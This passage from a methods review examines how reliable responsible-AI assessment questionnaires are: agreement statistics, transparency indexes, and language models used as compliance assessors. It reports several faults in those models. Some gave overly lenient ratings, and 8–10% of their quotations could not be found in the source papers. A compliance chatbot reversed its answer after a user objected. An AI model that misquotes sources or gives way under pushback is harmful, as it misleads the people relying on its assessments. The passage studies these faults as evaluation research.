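Cronbach's alpha rises with the number of questions, even if they are only weakly related. With an average correlation of 0.1 between questions, the RAI bank's four contestability questions would have an alpha of 0.31, its 57 accountability questions 0.86, and all 245 questions 0.96. A developer could report 0.96 as excellent reliability without testing whether two assessors give the same answers for the same organisation.

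*Bridging technology and sustainability*, a survey on environmentally friendly AI in Indian banks, uses Cronbach's alpha and related statistics to assess the reliability of its 30-item questionnaire. This is normal for an opinion survey, in which people report their own views. For an assessment, these statistics leave out the most important check, which is whether two managers at the same bank would describe its AI the same way. A manager who answers yes to every question can even help to raise alpha, if managers at other banks answer no to every question.

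It is just as easy to mistake stability for agreement. In the children's guidance project, Meng had three rule-based programs score 353 sentences and reported Krippendorff's alphas from 0.93 to 1.0. The programs applied the same kind of rules at strict, moderate and loose settings, so the result shows that the scores barely depend on the setting. Three people reading the sentences could have disagreed much more.

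### What researchers have measured

The highest published agreement figures come from fairly narrow tasks. For *Evaluation Cards*, a scheme for reporting the results of AI tests, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 730 recommendations from 52 papers. Two reviewers separately sorted each recommendation by type, intent and other features. Kappa was between 0.87 and 0.90 where an item could have only one label, and Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.92 and 0.96 where it could have several. This is excellent agreement, but the reviewers only had to classify sentences, not check whether a company's statements were true.

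*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their models. Two researchers separately scored ten companies and agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 pairs of scores. Kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.67, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 55%.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, two scorers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 company-indicator pairs, up from 85.3% the year before. If chance agreement had stayed at its 2023 level of 55%, kappa would be about 0.76, but this is only a guess because the researchers have changed the companies and indicators since then.

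The 2025 scorers disagreed on about 11 indicators per company. After seeing their first results, the companies clarified, corrected or updated information on an average of 19 indicators each. Some of these changes may not have affected a score, but two people who read the same incomplete documents can easily agree on a wrong answer. Inviting the organisation to respond is therefore a useful check in addition to a second assessor, although the organisation will be keener to correct scores that are too low.

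Overall agreement can also be high when agreement on one part of the scale is low. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that two coders rated 11 AI benchmarks on eight features and agreed on 81 of 88 ratings, with a kappa of 0.85. They agreed completely on three features, but kappa was only 0.58 on another, where they often disagreed about the boundary between two scores.

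A rating scale for banks shows how wording can create or prevent such disputes. Ratzan and Rahman developed it to measure how mature a bank's responsible AI programme is, and Shams and colleagues cite it as "valid and reliable". Assessors rate each item from 1 to 5. On investment, a 4 means the bank spends about 5% of its IT budget on responsible AI, and a 5 means it spends more, so two assessors with the same accounts should nearly always agree. On culture, a 3 means a "moderate perception" of an AI culture and a 4 means a "heavy" one, but those words don't define the boundary between the two ratings.

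### ALTAI and the government questionnaires

There seems to be no published test in which several assessors independently complete ALTAI for the same system. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) comes fairly close, because eight researchers from universities and industry used ALTAI on one driver-assistance system. However, they worked in turn: two wrote a draft, two others refined it with them, and the remaining four reviewed the result from an industrial point of view. This is a sensible way to produce one good assessment, but it can't show how far eight separate assessments would have differed, and the later reviewers had already seen the earlier answers.

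The trials of government tools described earlier measured things such as how often an assessment ended at screening, or whether the New South Wales rules gave the expected risk level, but not whether different assessors agreed. Canadian officials told Kaye that the quality of assessments varied, which is a reason to expect disagreement but doesn't measure it.

A government could run the missing test cheaply. It could choose ten systems that departments have already assessed, give the same documents to two officials who don't know the earlier results, and have each complete the form alone. In a second round, each official would interview the staff separately. If the officials agreed in the first round but often disagreed in the second, they would be interpreting the form the same way but hearing different things in their interviews. Interviewing more people would help with that much more than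 better definitions would.

### Common errors in reporting agreement

Caban examined 55 papers from 2022 to 2026, mostly on testing AI agents, to see how they reported agreement:

| What the paper reports | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| No measure of agreement | 26 |
| A measure that doesn't suit the design | 11 |
| Only the percentage of matching answers | 5 |
| A suitable measure, with no standard for judging it | 2 |
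| A suitable measure, with reasons and a standard | 11 |

Caban counts 26 papers without a chance-corrected figure. The five that report only a percentage also lack one, so the total seems to be 31.

Some errors in the second row would be easy to repeat with a question bank. Five papers used an unweighted measure on an ordered scale, so a slight disagreement counted as much as a complete one. Four treated repeated runs of one model as if they were different assessors. One paper used a suitable measure but described the result too generously, calling an alpha of 0.585 "decent" although it is below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions.

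The scan isn't a fair sample of AI research, because Caban chose papers to illustrate different kinds of failure. Five of the 55 papers had no ratings of their own and so no agreement to report. Whether a measure suits a design is also disputable. Caban and three language models coded all the papers separately, and their estimates of the share with some misuse ranged from 61% to 84%.

### Language models as assessors

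That coding exercise is also a good test of whether language models can fill in a questionnaire about a document. The three models came from different companies, and each read the full text of every paper. On the factual question of which measure a paper reported, Krippendorff's alpha for the four coders was 0.83. On the three questions that needed interpretation, such as whether the measure suited the design, alpha was between 0.37 and 0.54.

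Each model was very consistent with itself, giving the same answer to the factual question across five runs at least 95% of the time. So the low agreement on the harder questions probably came more from different readings of the instructions than from random variation. For an assessment bank, this is another reason to prefer "Is there a written procedure for setting aside a ranking?" to "Is human oversight adequate?" when a model will answer.

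The models also had to quote the sentence each answer was based on. A program that searched the papers for these quotations couldn't find 8% to 10% of them at all. An organisation that uses a model to complete its assessment should run the same check, which takes almost no effort.

A quotation can be real and still not support the conclusion drawn from it. The tool in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* read the documents of two open-source systems and proposed 15 facts, each with a quotation and its location. A rule about sorting people by biometric features determined one system's risk level, but two experts commented that the documents alone didn't support applying that rule. Experts also disagreed about the requirements the tool wrote. One expert gave two requirements a 2 for correctness because the word "must" created a duty that wasn't in the law, while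 another gave both a 5.

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed comparison with human assessors. It used a language model to write 120 extracts from the technical documents of invented high-risk systems, some of which broke an article of the EU AI Act. Each extract went to three of six people with legal training, who rated the probability that the system complied on a scale from 1 to 5.

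Agreement among the legal experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.65, just below the minimum for tentative conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two experts. On average, one rated systems 0.9 points lower than their colleagues did, and the other 0.6 points higher. Without these two, alpha would have been 0.79. On the five-point scale, a company could therefore have scored about 1.5 points lower with the stricter expert than with the more lenient one. In the worst case, one expert rated a credit-scoring system's risk management 1 and two rated it 5. The experts could mark a rating as difficult but rarely did, which suggests assessors don't reliably notice when a colleague would disagree.

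Ten language models then rated the same extracts. Their weighted kappas with the median expert rating ranged from 0.62 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.86 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was within one point of the median on all but seven extracts. The median of three ratings removes much of each expert's individual bias, so it is easier to agree with than a single expert is. Gemini's kappa therefore doesn't show that it was more reliable than the experts.

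The task may also have suited the models, because a language model had written the extracts and planned the violations in them. Real documents are probably messier. The test involved no interviews, so it didn't measure the ability to notice when a manager is avoiding a question. The ten models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better on the same extracts.

Some models were too lenient. The o3 mini model rated systems above the median in 54% of cases and below it in 2%. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh and critical reduced its leniency but made its ratings worse in other respects. Leniency is a serious fault because a supplier can keep resubmitting a document with small changes until it passes. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could tailor their documents to get better ratings from a model.

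Public compliance chatbots can also give inconsistent answers. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 free tools that are supposed to show what the Act requires of a system. For the same prompt, one chatbot gave a wrong result when it ran on GPT-4o and a correct one when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot wrongly classed a system as prohibited, then correctly changed its answer to high-risk after the user objected. A user who objects to a correct answer might get it changed just as easily. An assessor should record the model and its version with every answer, and should raise any objection in a separate session that has no access to the first.

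Tao and colleagues had two people code the tools separately and then resolve their differences. They did not calculate an agreement figure because the task was small.

### Whether better answers go with better systems

Two assessors can agree perfectly that the housing office has an appeals policy, even if no appeal has ever succeeded. Agreement is therefore not evidence of construct validity. Poor agreement does make construct validity harder to show, though, because errors in a score weaken its correlation with everything else:

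observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome)

If a score has a reliability of 0.65 and the outcome is free of error, a true correlation of 0.50 will appear as 0.40.

In their work on banks, Ratzan and Rahman compared scores from their instrument with a second measure, which gives a company points for public signs of responsible AI, such as published principles, press articles and job advertisements. The correlation was 0.88. They also used their own method to rate environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, a related but different quality, and this correlated with the responsible AI score at 0.55. The first correlation is higher than the second, as Campbell and Fiske's test requires.

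The pattern is less convincing for ESG. The researchers' ESG ratings correlated at only 0.53 with those of Sustainalytics, a commercial ratings firm, slightly below the 0.55 correlation between the two qualities. The rating method therefore seems to matter about as much as the quality being rated.

The correlation of 0.88 also has a simple explanation, since both measures give banks credit for visible structures. The instrument gives a high score to a bank with a formal responsible AI department, and the second measure gives points for a centre or working group on the subject. Neither measures whether a bank refuses loans to people it should accept, which a borrower would want the score to predict.

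Other projects have also compared documents with documents. Meng found correlations of 0.21 and 0.40 between scores for UNICEF's requirements and how often three outside texts on AI and crime mentioned related auditing measures. Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes an index of how much influence affected people have over AI developers, and proposes checking it against other indexes of transparency and accountability. The paper reports scores for companies but no such correlations. Mushkani acknowledges that a company could raise its score by publishing documents without changing what it does. Comparing the index with others that also reward publication wouldn't detect this.

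None of the studies described here links better answers on a responsible AI questionnaire to better system behaviour or fewer incidents. That includes the studies of both CSIRO banks, ALTAI and the Canadian tool.

Such a study would be difficult because serious incidents are rare. Suppose researchers follow 100 systems for a year, half with good scores and half with bad ones, and five have an incident. Even if only one of the five is in the good half, that would be weak evidence that the bank works, because a split at least that favourable would happen by chance about 18% of the time. Organisations with good scores may also report more of their incidents.

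Testing how the systems behave would be more practical than waiting for incidents. Researchers could take 40 systems that rank applicants and have two assessors use the question bank to score the organisation behind each one. They could then give every system the same invented applicants, including pairs who differ only in disability or postcode, and send each organisation a few appeals that ought to succeed. If the organisations with high scores treated the paired applicants more equally and corrected more mistakes, that would be evidence that the scores reflect how applicants are treated.
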